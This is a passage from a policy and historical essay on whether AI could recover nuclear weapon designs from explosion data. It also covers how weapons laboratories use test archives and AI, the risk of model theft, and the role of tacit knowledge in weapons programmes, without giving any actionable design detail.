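where V is the set of prediction programs that the analyst is able to use. H_V(X) is the smallest average error, measured in bits, that any of those programs can achieve without the record, and H_V(X|Y) is the smallest they can achieve with it. If V includes every possible program, the measure becomes ordinary mutual information. With a limited set, processing can increase it. Decryption does so, because a program that predicts plans from plain text will do far better after decryption than before.

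This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the inequality as proof that better software won't find anything new, but it doesn't contradict the inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the same measure to training data, explains that a processed feature makes existing information more usable but creates no new information.

It matters whether the explosion has hidden the design information or destroyed it. Encryption hides a message without destroying it, because each plain text has its own encrypted version and the key reverses the process. If an explosion's records were like this, each of the 1,024 designs would leave its own pattern, however hard to read, and a future program might recover all 10 bits. But if many designs leave the same pattern, the records don't contain the bits needed to tell those designs apart, so no program could recover them from the records alone.

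Absorption in the Earth weakens the fast vibrations so much that the information they carried is lost in practice. Each frequency weakens by a known amount, so a program could in principle amplify it again, but the program would also amplify the noise, which after a long journey is far stronger than what remains of the fast vibrations. Fresh debris may still contain details that today's methods miss, although the explosion has destroyed the arrangement of the parts.

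Testing today's programs can't settle which kind of loss has occurred, because a program fails in the same way whether the information is missing or the program isn't good enough to find it. Physical evidence, such as absorption measurements and experiments like the one in 1993, is more useful. On that evidence, it is reasonable to be confident that the information is missing from distant seismic records, but not from a well-preserved debris sample or a complete gamma-ray spectrum.

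Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, go further than Xu and colleagues and argue that computation can create information. Their term "epiplexity" means the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that became better than any human at board games by playing against itself. It started with no human games, only the rules, which take little space to write down. Yet the finished program is large and contains a lot of knowledge about how to play. Finzi and colleagues think it misses the point to conclude, as the standard theory seems to imply, that the program learned little or nothing.

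AlphaZero worked out the consequences of a game's rules, but it could not work out which moves two strangers made in a private game yesterday, because the rules permit many games. Likewise, more computation can show what each of 128 designs would do, but it can't reveal which one a state exploded if all 128 would leave the same record.

Another possible danger is that a program might work out a weapon design from physics alone, as AlphaZero worked out strategies from the rules. Restricting explosion records would not stop such a program, because it would not need them. But it would be at a disadvantage compared with AlphaZero, which could check every move against exact rules. Simulations of nuclear weapons are approximations, and weapons laboratories check theirs against real tests.

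### Outside knowledge

The condition about additional information sources is the weakest point in the argument that AI can't extract a design. A modern AI program may have learned from textbooks, declassified histories and physics simulations, and it can use that knowledge to rule out candidate designs that fit the record but could not work.

In the toy case, suppose that a rule from physics excludes three quarters of the designs in every yield class. An analyst who knows the class now faces 32 designs instead of 128. The answer has improved by 2 bits, but those bits came from the rule. The analyst could have applied it before the explosion and cut the original list from 1,024 to 256. If K is the outside knowledge, the sum is

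I(X;Y,K) = I(X;K) + I(X;Y|K)

The first term on the right is the information from the knowledge alone, and the second is the information the record adds for someone who already has that knowledge. Because there are only eight possible classes, the record can add at most 3 bits for any reader.

| What the analyst has | Bits from outside knowledge | Bits from the record | Designs left |
|---|---|---|---|
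| The list alone | 0 | 0 | 1,024 |
| The record | 0 | 3 | 128 |
| The record and a rule that excludes three quarters | 2 | 3 | 32 |
| The record and knowledge that leaves one design in each class | 7 | 3 | 1 |

The last row should concern a government most. The record is the same as before, but it now completes the identification. American chemists were in a somewhat similar position in 1949, when they examined debris from a Soviet bomb that closely resembled their own. A record that is harmless in most people's hands may therefore reveal a lot to a few. AI could increase their number by making scattered knowledge easier to collect and apply.

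Even so, the analyst in the last row had eight complete designs before the explosion. Learning which one a rival used is valuable intelligence, but someone who wanted to build a weapon would already have had eight to choose from. The record would help that person much more if the designs were untested ideas, because identifying the one that exploded would show that it worked. Such confirmation can save years, although the builder must already have the idea. Bethe's story about British scientists and Soviet fallout, if true, would be an example.

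Outside knowledge can also mislead. If a rule wrongly excludes the true design, the analyst will have a shorter list and more confidence in a wrong answer. Before China's first test, American analysts assumed that any new nuclear power would start with plutonium, and they learned otherwise only from the debris. An AI program that had learned mainly from public writing about weapons would pick up the mistakes in that writing, along with the gaps left by secrecy. Its users would have trouble noticing these problems because they would have no confirmed designs to compare its answers with.

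For most explosion records, then, the greater risk comes from the information already built into the program. A dataset of secret designs, or a simulator that accurately predicts how a design performs, would be dangerous even without an explosion record. Detailed measurements made close to a device are a separate concern because they may provide many more than 3 bits of information.

### Estimating the yield of a very small test

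*Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant recent example of AI applied to measurements taken at close range. It concerns tests too small for the IMS to detect, with yields below a tonne of TNT. The nuclear-armed states largely agree that the CTBT bans any test with a self-sustaining chain reaction, in which the number of atoms splitting grows or holds steady over time. They may still carry out experiments in which the reaction dies away. It is hard to show afterwards which kind of experiment took place.

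Under the proposal, inspectors would visit the site between a month and a year after a test and measure gamma rays from the remaining debris. A program would then estimate the yield. No public measurements of this kind exist for training the program, so the researchers simulated 66 million. For each simulated spectrum, they gave the program 82 ratios between peak strengths.

They gave the program two tasks, deciding whether the yield was above or below a chosen threshold and estimating the yield itself. They compared six methods on the threshold task and chose one that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A simple neural network did slightly worse.

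With a threshold of 1 kilogram of TNT, the program was right more than 95 per cent of the time even when the true yield was within 100 grams of the threshold. With a threshold of 10 kilograms, it wrongly flagged 13 per cent of tests with a true yield of 9 kilograms as violations, and wrongly cleared 2 per cent of those at 13 kilograms. When it estimated the yield directly, over a range from 1 gram to 100 kilograms, the average error was 12.4 per cent. About four fifths of its estimates were between 16.5 per cent too low and 19.7 per cent too high.

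These are impressive results for a difficult inverse problem, since the measurements also depend on facts that inspectors may not know, such as the time since the test and the amount of plutonium in it. The program could still learn to estimate the yield, but only because the yield affects the peaks in ways that the other unknowns don't fully reproduce. Better analysis can recover information that has this kind of distinct effect on the data.

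Many of the 82 ratios were redundant. A program that used only the most informative ones did almost as well on the threshold task. The extra ratios, like additional seismic stations, added little because they measured much the same thing.

The program could not directly determine whether the chain reaction had sustained itself, which the treaty's standard depends on. The reaction affects the debris spectrum only through the yield, so two tests with the same yield could produce the same measurement even if the reaction had sustained itself in only one of them. Above a certain yield, the reaction must have sustained itself, because one that dies away can't release that much energy. Below that yield, inspectors would need other information about the test.

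This gap led de Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues to suggest that a treaty limit based on yield would be easier to verify than the present standard. During the CTBT negotiations, the United States had proposed a limit of 1.8 kilograms and Britain one of 45 kilograms. Inspectors could also verify a yield limit while learning less about the test. A program that reports only whether the yield was above or below the limit conveys at most 1 bit, however much information the spectrum contains. A yield estimate would tell inspectors more than they need to know, and the host may consider it sensitive. The full spectrum would still need protection.

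### Training on simulations alone

The accuracy figures describe how well the program did on simulated measurements it had not seen before. The same simulator produced the measurements for training and for testing, so if the simulator left out something that happens in a real test, the program would have learned the wrong relationship and still scored well. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues don't expect real data from such tests to become readily available for training, but they suggest that even a small amount could help adapt the program to reality.

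When they trained the AI on a narrow range of yields, its estimates were accurate inside that range but badly wrong outside it. They therefore recommend training on a wide range of conditions, even when the inspectors think they know roughly what happened.

The program also did better at low yields when the researchers gave it the time since the test, which inspectors might be able to work out from satellite images of activity at the site. But an inaccurate figure could make its estimates worse than they would be without one.

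To infer a design with the same approach, someone would need simulated records from many different designs, and the simulations would have to be accurate enough to capture whatever small differences the designs produced. The yield study avoided this problem because its simulator took the yield as an input and modelled the radiation that a test of that yield would leave behind. It did not have to predict a particular weapon's yield.

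A simulator that could reliably make that prediction for many designs would already contain much of the knowledge the program was supposed to extract. Weapons laboratories are best placed to build one because they can check it against secret designs and the records of their own tests.

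## What weapons laboratories learn from their own test records

In an underground nuclear test in Nevada, hundreds of cables connected a rack of instruments near the device to trailers full of recording equipment. The instruments had to send their readings before the explosion destroyed the rack. *Clouds and craters* (Gibson, 2025) quotes Mary Hockaday, a retired Los Alamos physicist who ran such measurements, on spending months preparing for "this one shot, a nanosecond to get the data". A nanosecond is a billionth of a second. The shortest variation a distant seismic station can usually detect lasts about a hundred million times longer.

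Diagnostic data like these describe the device while it is working. The analysts also know exactly what exploded, which matters at least as much as being close to the explosion.

### Why a known design makes a record more valuable

In machine learning, a labelled example is a piece of data paired with the right answer, such as a photograph marked "cat". A weapons laboratory has labelled examples of nuclear explosions because it can match each set of measurements to the design that produced them. Monitoring data may be labelled "explosion" or "earthquake", but nobody outside the testing state can label them with the design.

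A little algebra shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that a measured effect y depends on a single feature of the device, x, through a constant k that nobody knows:

y = kx

Suppose y = kx. A laboratory that built a device with x = 5 and measured y = 20 can work out that k = 4 and predict that a device with x = 6 would give y = 24. An outsider who measured the same y knows only that kx = 20, which fits k = 4 and x = 5, k = 10 and x = 2, and any number of other pairs.

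More explosions don't solve the outsider's problem, because each new device adds another unknown x. After n explosions of different devices, the outsider has n equations and n + 1 unknowns. The laboratory already knows each x, so it can use one test to find k and the other n − 1 to check the formula. The outsider can still learn ratios, since a device that gave 40 must have twice the x of one that gave 20. Similarly, seismologists know the relative sizes of North Korea's tests far better than their yields in kilotons.

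No simple formula connects a real weapon's many features to its test results, so even a laboratory with a thousand tests can't learn the connection from the tests alone. Its scientists start with the laws of physics, which they write into simulation programs, or codes. They then run a code on the design of a device from the archive and compare its results with the measurements. Jessica Thrussell, a Los Alamos physicist, told Gibson that when her code models an old underground test well, she is more confident in its predictions for new designs. Failed tests are useful too, because a code should also reproduce failures.

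Labels also make old films more useful. Los Alamos recently paired films of how explosions affected vehicles and buildings with the reports that describe those experiments. According to Tim Goorley, the laboratory's chief scientist for weapons effects, this lets researchers quantify the blast pressure, wind and heat, and the damage they caused.

Even researchers who only want to detect explosions are short of good examples. EarthScope's *Nuclear explosion monitoring gets new dataset* notes that few comprehensive datasets combine several types of sensor with well-characterised explosions. Rebecca Rodd of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and colleagues have published such a dataset to help test detection software.

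### Maintaining weapons without explosive tests

The United States carried out its last nuclear test, called Divider, in September 1992. By then it had conducted 928 tests in Nevada, 828 of them underground. American weapons have since aged, and engineers have replaced some of their parts, but nobody has exploded one to check that it still works. The laboratories instead rely on the stockpile stewardship programme, which combines inspections of the weapons, the old test records, new experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and computer simulation.

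Each experiment covers part of what happens in a weapon. At one Los Alamos facility, powerful X-ray machines photograph mock components, with another metal in place of plutonium, during a conventional explosion. New data can arrive slowly. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes a test that took eight years to carry out, starting as a project in 2017. In September 2025, another facility at the laboratory took its first series of images of a moving plutonium sample since 2007, to study the metal's physical properties.

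Scientists in Nevada carry out subcritical experiments, which never reach a self-sustaining chain reaction. One produced data on more than 200 channels and went as predicted, according to Nevada National Security Sites' *NNSA successfully executes subcritical experiment at NNSS’ PULSE facility*. A private company is building a fusion plant in Albuquerque to expose weapon parts to stresses like those of a nuclear blast. Its developers expect it to be ready by the end of the decade, according to a Wall Street Journal report that nuclear-news reposted as *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026).

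Researchers use simulation to connect these partial results. The largest machine for this is El Capitan, a supercomputer at Livermore that cost $600 million, according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025). It was the fastest in the world when Livermore dedicated it in January 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025) gives its capacity as 2.79 exaflops, or 2.79 quintillion calculations per second. Researchers can use it to simulate weapons in three dimensions and run machine-learning tools alongside the simulations.

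Los Alamos wrote most of its weapons codes for ordinary processors, but El Capitan gets most of its computing power from graphics processors, which need different instructions. In spring 2026, the laboratory's scientists were still rewriting their codes and preparing to demonstrate three-dimensional stockpile simulations on the machine. El Capitan can run more detailed calculations than its predecessors, but the best check on those calculations is still the old test records, which are the only American measurements of complete nuclear explosions.

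The laboratories have used this approach to keep changing their weapons. In 2025 they completed an update of the W88, a submarine warhead that entered service in 1988, and Los Alamos is designing the W93, which it calls the country's first new weapon in nearly 30 years. Outsiders can't easily judge how well stewardship works, because the most direct check would be an explosive test, which stewardship is meant to replace.

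### What AI contributes

So far, the best-documented use of AI in this work is finding old documents. The classified library at Los Alamos has more than 10 million items, including films, drawings and handwritten notebooks, and its staff answer about 1,500 requests a year from researchers. The laboratory calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index eight decades of weapons documents.

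A system called Terrier now does much of this work. Its software turns scanned pages into digital text, and language models then summarise each document and pick out keywords. The developers use these keywords to link the document to a map of weapons concepts that experts can review. When a researcher asks Terrier's chatbot a question, it searches more than two million documents and returns results from them, whereas an ordinary chatbot might answer from memory. The developers also had to make sure that users could see only the files they had permission to see.

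AI can also approximate slow simulations quickly. Researchers run the full simulation many times, then train a program to predict its results. The U.S. Department of Energy's 2023 strategy reports that such programs have been up to 1,000 times faster, with only a limited loss of accuracy. The speed lets designers look at many more options.

Training a model of this sort typically takes tens of thousands to millions of examples, according to the strategy, but the United States has carried out only about a thousand nuclear tests. Most of the examples therefore have to come from simulations, and the model will learn any mistakes in them. The program that estimated the yields of very small tests had the same weakness, but the laboratories can at least compare their own programs' results with real explosions of known design.

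The laboratories began using general-purpose models more recently. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that the American weapons laboratories share. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) presented Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that its engineers had developed with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. The agency said that these tools had greatly shortened the path from design to flight test and cut the cost. Aires Tide is good evidence that AI can speed up engineering, but little evidence of AI's value in nuclear design, because the vehicle is not a nuclear explosive.

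In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to lead the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI. One of its aims is to turn old nuclear reports, images and drawings into data that researchers can search and use in simulations. Linking these data to the results of past tests, as planned, would produce labelled examples on a large scale. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, said of the archive in Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, "No doubt there's interesting stuff in there they haven't found."

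A later version of the programme, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, aims to use AI to cut the development of weapon components and whole systems "from years to months". People who want support for the programme set this target. A Livermore official was more cautious in June 2026, when the laboratory put a new computer cluster called Lynx into service. He said that conventional high-performance computing would be its "bread and butter" and that staff were still trying to figure out how to use AI in their work (Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* (2026)).

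The same Genesis document asserts that scientists can determine the design of an exploded device by combining radiation measurements with analysis of its debris. The department wants AI to speed up this work so that the United States could quickly identify who was behind a nuclear attack. The document gives no evidence of how complete such a reconstruction would be, and a government that wants to deter attackers has a reason to sound confident. But the claim fits the experience of 1949 and 1953, when American analysts compared Soviet debris with what they knew of their own designs. The department cites its history of weapons design as an advantage in this work. An archive of labelled tests may therefore help its owner interpret someone else's debris.

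### The risk of theft

These projects make design knowledge easier for authorised people to use, but some of the same changes could also help a thief. The archive's disorder used to protect it a little. Someone who copied a million pages in the 1990s would have had to work out which ones mattered, whereas a stolen copy of a well-organised index would show where to look. Disorder is becoming less of a protection anyway, because thieves can now use AI to sort what they steal.

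A model trained on the archive could be a bigger problem. The 2023 strategy proposed tuning general models on classified data to create an assistant for weapons designers, especially new ones. According to the Livermore Valley Chamber of Commerce's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory’s El Capitan verified as the world’s fastest supercomputer*, El Capitan will support such assistants. Terrier retrieves separate documents, so it can withhold one from a particular user. It is much harder to restrict what each user can learn from a model trained on thousands of documents. All the model's knowledge is in its weights, a single set of numbers that a person with access could copy.

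CSIS, a think tank in Washington, warns in *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* that foreign governments are keen to steal model weights and training data. It adds that the closed networks used for nuclear weapons work are "not immune to cyberattacks", and that every new partner or cloud connection gives intruders another possible way in. However, most of its argument concerns unclassified research and the AI companies' own secrets, and it gives no example of anyone stealing a model trained on weapons data.

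The way the laboratories store their data also affects the risk. The 2023 strategy favoured leaving data at separate sites, each in charge of its own security rules. The Genesis plan for historic records includes a "secure centralized archive", according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security*. A central archive makes consistent controls easier to apply, but a single break-in could expose more. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system for Secret/Restricted Data, set up with Amazon Web Services. This adds a company to the organisations that have to keep the data safe, though it doesn't mean the data are on the public internet.

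The usual reply to these concerns is that the archives are classified. Users need a security clearance and a specific reason to see a file, and Los Alamos staff check its software for tampering and weaknesses. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* promises a selective review of nuclear security uses and advice from company researchers with clearances. These measures should make theft much harder, but they are less reliable against an insider, as Los Alamos learned from Klaus Fuchs. An insider who copied a trained model might take far more information than one person could remember or photograph.

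A second reply is that a stolen model would not be enough, because its answers still need expert judgement. The laboratories' own rules support this. The 2023 strategy limits AI in high-stakes decisions to validated solutions or human-supervised work until researchers can establish how far to trust it. A thief who had the model but not the original records would also struggle to tell whether an answer came from those records or was made up.

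This is reassuring about a small group with no weapons experts, but much less so about a rival state with its own laboratories. Such a state could test the model's answers against its own designs and experiments, so it would probably gain the most from the theft. It would also already have nuclear weapons, so the main danger is that it would improve them faster. A country with a young weapons programme may be the most worrying thief, because it could have enough specialists to use the model and still have a lot to learn from it.

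### States and groups without an archive

A state that has never tested a weapon can't make up for the missing archive by collecting other countries' seismic records because, as in the algebra above, more records would bring more unknown designs. It can't rely on simulations alone either, because it would have no measured explosions of known design to check its codes against.

A state can build a first weapon without test records of its own, as every nuclear-armed state that tested a first device did, though some had help from allies or spies. Test records matter more for improving a weapon, or for predicting how it will perform after modifications or decades in storage. A group without a state's resources would be further behind, because it would also lack the laboratories and experiments that make those records useful.

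Explosive testing is the most direct way to build an archive of test records, and the United States has the least to gain if every country does it. Losey (2025) reports in *Experts* that specialists expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed full tests, which would give them a chance to catch up. China or Russia might record the American explosions from a distance, but they would learn far more about weapon design from instruments beside their own devices.

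## Whether data or AI can replace practical experience

Even if an analyst somehow worked out a complete weapon design from explosion records, someone would still have to obtain the nuclear material, make the parts and find out why the first attempts failed.

James Frank, an experienced weapons designer at Livermore, told American officials in the late 1960s that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find "the transfer of knowledge and understanding" much more difficult. He disagreed with many people's view after the Second World War that a spy could carry the secret of the atomic bomb on a few sheets of paper. The National Security Archive published the declassified record of his briefings in 2025.

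Sociologists distinguish between explicit and tacit knowledge. People can write down explicit knowledge and send it to a stranger, but they acquire tacit knowledge through practice or from someone who already has it. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes a definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" put into explicit form. The "perhaps" matters for AI because a language model might be able to supply advice that nobody has bothered to write down, but not a skill that words can't convey.

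### Building a laser from instructions

In the summer of 1971, the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it early in 1970. The laser was small and fairly cheap, its inventors had published articles about it, and someone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days.

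Yet Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, reported that nobody he had spoken to had made a TEA laser work from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a place with a working laser, or hired someone who had worked there. One group built what looked like an exact copy of a successful laser, could not get it to work, and gave up.

In a 2021 *Q&A* in Physics Today, Collins described one reason that attempts to build a laser failed. The laser needed a large, heavy capacitor, which stores electric charge. People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire to the laser too long. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold it close to the top of the laser. The diagram was correct, but it didn't show that the wire's length mattered.

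The experts did not fully understand the laser either. One builder told Collins that he had four contradictory theories of how it worked. Another laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. One British team found this impossible. Another filed the electrodes roughly into shape, and an American team used lengths of banister rail, both with complete success.

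Some of the missing knowledge was not tacit. Scientists competed with one another, and one admitted to having told visitors the truth "but not the whole truth". Later articles were more helpful than early ones. One included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that used it first telephoned its authors to check the figures.

This was a small study of one device, and Collins accepted that a laboratory might have reinvented the laser without help. But the builders who failed had access to published descriptions and circuit diagrams, which gave them far more information than anyone has extracted from recordings of a distant explosion.

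### The evidence from weapons programmes

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that tacit knowledge is crucial to developing nuclear weapons. They based this on the history of national programmes and their interviews with designers at Los Alamos and Livermore.

The first bomb designers expected the job to be easier than it was. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in a newspaper article about their research, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too simple. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

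The Soviet Union then tried to copy the American bomb. In June 1945, Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of it, but the copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain also tried to copy the bomb, with the help of scientists who had worked on it. It too took longer than the Americans, and it ended up with a significantly different design.

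However, both countries also had to build a nuclear industry after a ruinous war. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the Soviet Union needed a massive effort to produce plutonium, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from a lack of skills.

Livermore's early history avoids that problem, because the laboratory didn't have to produce its own nuclear material. It opened in 1952 with access to all the written knowledge at Los Alamos, and its first two tests failed. One did not even knock down the tower that held the device. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis attributes the failures partly to lack of experience. But Livermore had also chosen a design quite unlike the Los Alamos weapons, and experienced designers might have failed at it too.

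Dennis also discusses press reports that China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enriched uranium in 1982. If the reports are right, the gift seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's programme. Iraq had no such gift but spent heavily for about a decade. MacKenzie wrote in the London Review of Books in 1997 that Iraq had employed up to 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, searched all the available literature and bought equipment from Western companies. Its staff could not learn to use that equipment quickly enough. When Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, it still had not solved all the problems of producing the material or designing a weapon.

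The interviews concerned a different skill, the ability to judge when to trust a simulation code. Designers at the American laboratories stressed that their codes did not remove the need for this judgement. In 1995, the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers. Dennis reports that the laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapon designer.

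MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped everywhere, and the last designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. The physics would remain in textbooks, but a state that wanted a bomb would have to repeat much of the original process of invention. They thought that even a test ban could cause some knowledge to disappear.

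They found nothing to rule out a crude device put together fairly quickly by people willing to take shortcuts, and thought South Africa had to some extent done this. Their argument is more convincing for the compact, sophisticated weapons that fit on missiles.

In a 2007 reply, the sociologist Benjamin Sims argued that weapons knowledge is spread across many specialist groups, and that it changes rather than vanishes. The American laboratories seem to fit this description, since their staff have lost experience of explosive testing but gained skill in simulation. Sims's view makes uninvention less likely, but it doesn't support the idea that a weapon could be recovered from data, because if the necessary knowledge is divided among many groups, a design contains only part of it.

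Tacit knowledge can also become explicit over time. MacKenzie accepted in 1997 that much of what bomb makers knew in 1945 had since been written down or built into machines that replaced skilled workers. In Dennis's example from biology, copying DNA in a test tube once depended on the one technician in each laboratory who had the right touch, but laboratories now buy a machine for it.

Carrigan describes a similar case in Iran, where engineers lost many uranium centrifuges before they traced the cause to a small mistake in how technicians handled the parts. The mistake took some time to find, but the engineers could then explain it in a sentence.

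Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats a weapons programme as a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs that deteriorates if nobody maintains it. But he thinks a disarmed state could probably rebuild its weapons if it was determined enough to ignore the time, difficulty and cost. Dennis likewise concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme without stopping it, which seems a fair reading of the Soviet and British cases.

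### The Nth Country Experiment

In May 1964, Livermore began an experiment to test whether a few capable physicists could design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified information. The physicists had little or no experience in nuclear physics, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019). The experiment's name came from the worry at the time about which country would get the bomb next.

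The laboratory started with two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could read anything in the open literature, use the laboratory's computers and ask for unclassified technical help. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because the managers feared that a raised eyebrow might give away an answer.

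The managers expected the experiment to last a year. It took almost three, though the physicists worked part-time and put in about three person-years in total. They chose the harder of the two types of bomb that the United States used in 1945, partly because they found it a more appealing problem. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that a real Nth country's government might care more about quick results than about an interesting problem.

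In April 1967, the design went through a "hypothetical test", in which nobody built or exploded anything. Dobson later recalled Frank telling them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of roughly the same order as Hiroshima. A State Department announcement called the design workable. The US government still withholds the main conclusions and most of the details, so outsiders have to rely on these judgements.

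This is strong evidence that physicists can design a first bomb without learning from people who have already made one. However, Frank said that all three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates, and he doubted that just any three could have done it. Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, they also knew that a bomb was possible and could read 20 years of published research.

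Dobson and Selden thought their design was credible without a test, but they saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing". MacKenzie and Spinardi were also more doubtful about sophisticated weapons than crude ones.

The physicists did all this without any records of foreign explosions. Anyone able to reconstruct a weapon from faint and ambiguous signals could presumably also do what they did. Explosion data therefore seem an unpromising route to a first bomb, even if they contain some information about the design.

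### What the experiment did not test

Frank told Dobson and Selden whether their design would work only after their final briefing at Livermore. He could do so because his laboratory had real weapons to compare it with. A country with no weapons would have had a plausible design but no one who could confirm that it would work. The users of an AI program that inferred a design would have the same problem, and they might understand the design less well than Dobson and Selden understood theirs.

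The report apparently contained enough engineering detail for a machine shop to make the device, but no machine shop tried. A paper exercise can't reveal the sort of problem that Collins's laser builders found only when they switched on a laser whose plans had also looked complete.

The experiment also assumed that the fictional country already had laboratories, factories and a supply of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains an explosive chain reaction. In the report's cost estimate, producing plutonium was the major expense. The plant would cost about $60 million in the money of the time and around $10 million a year to run, including the salaries of several hundred people, whereas the design had needed three physicists working part-time.

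A real programme would also have needed someone to organise all this. Dennis points out that the wartime American project required political approval, cooperation with Britain and Canada, and a manager who had just built the Pentagon. States usually have to train their own specialists too. Carrigan found that successful nuclear states almost never recruit foreigners for significant work. Instead, they often send their own scientists abroad to train, ostensibly for civilian energy programmes. Five South African laboratory heads, for example, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States.

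Fissile material is probably the largest obstacle, and it is also the one other governments are most likely to notice. Producing it usually takes large facilities or releases substances that inspectors can detect, whereas a weapon can be assembled in a small laboratory. An inferred design would not help a state hide an enrichment plant. It would matter more to a state that already had suitable material from a civilian programme, because that state would have fewer steps left.

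### Could AI supply the missing experience?

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that AI may lower the barrier of tacit knowledge. Companies train language models in mathematics, programming and science because customers will pay for these skills, and some of these skills also apply to weapons work. A model trained on open scientific literature and manuals might guide staff who would otherwise need an experienced teacher. Allison and Herzog think that, in the worst case, leading models could rival entire weapon design teams within a few years.

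Allison and Herzog discuss an objection from another scholar, Montgomery, that states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they have in the past. They answer that earlier technologies were specialised equipment, while AI is a general tool that many people already know how to use. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobbyist drone racers became the core of military drone operations. The comparison supports their point about adoption, but flying a military drone is much closer to flying a racing drone than weapons work is to using a chatbot.

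They also provide a simple model of the contest between states that want to hide a weapons programme and those trying to find it:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

The relative advantage index (RAI) is P, the ability to hide at time t, minus D, the ability to detect. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30, with the detectors ahead. If P doubled while D stayed the same, the index would rise to −10. A second doubling would bring it to +30, and hiding would then be more likely to succeed.

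Allison and Herzog call this a heuristic, not a prediction. They chose the starting values to reflect a general view that detection is ahead, rather than measuring them. The model is useful for showing how quickly a lead could disappear if AI helped one side much more than the other, but it assumes that AI can pass on tacit knowledge rather than testing whether it can.

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND, an American research organisation, address that question more directly, although they write about biological weapons. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) summarises their argument. They divide tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and argue that a person or an AI model can put the guidance for each into words. They conclude that governments and companies should stop assuming that tacit knowledge keeps untrained people from making biological weapons.

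Their main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist, who had no real scientific training but taught himself difficult chemistry, largely from online sources, and built a bomb. His case is a good reason not to rely on a lack of formal training as a safeguard. But Breivik also had to make choices that his instructions didn't cover and correct his own mistakes. He gained practical experience by doing the work, so the case does not show that written advice can replace it. He was also able to obtain his materials, and plutonium would be far harder to get.

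"Tacit knowledge" covers several things here, and AI would probably help with some much more than others.

| What is missing | Example | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Published facts that are hard to find | The literature that Dobson and Selden searched | Find and explain them quickly |
| Facts that experts keep to themselves | Details that laser builders held back | Little, unless someone has published them or the model can work them out |
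| The cause of an unexpected failure | The laser wire that was too long | Suggest causes for people to test |
| Skill with the hands | Assembling delicate equipment | Give advice, but people still need practice |
| Judgement about a simulation | Knowing when a weapons code is wrong | Offer an opinion that an outsider can't check against test results |

AI seems most likely to weaken Collins's result in the third row. A builder who gave a modern model a photograph of a laser on a bench might well get back a question about the length of the wire, and could test the suggestion in an afternoon. A weapons programme could use similar help with ordinary engineering. But this sort of advice depends on repeated attempts, which are expensive or conspicuous when they involve scarce nuclear material or an explosion.

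The sceptics put more weight on the physical work. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) reports a year-long study of expert opinion on AI and weapons of mass destruction, carried out for a US defence agency. The survey had about 150 questions, and between 20 and 42 people answered each of the main nuclear ones. Most respondents thought that AI could help with simulation and design if it had good data, but that secrecy limited the data and practical skills remained a barrier. Bajema and Zarka call AI "an accelerator, not an equaliser", because they expect it to help people with expertise and resources far more than novices.

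Several of the experts Bajema and Zarka interviewed said that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably can't act on the answers. Bajema and Zarka regard fissile material as the fundamental challenge in building nuclear weapons, and AI can't produce it. They think AI might help with running an enrichment plant or making components, especially for states still developing a programme. Established nuclear powers may gain less because they have already refined their designs.

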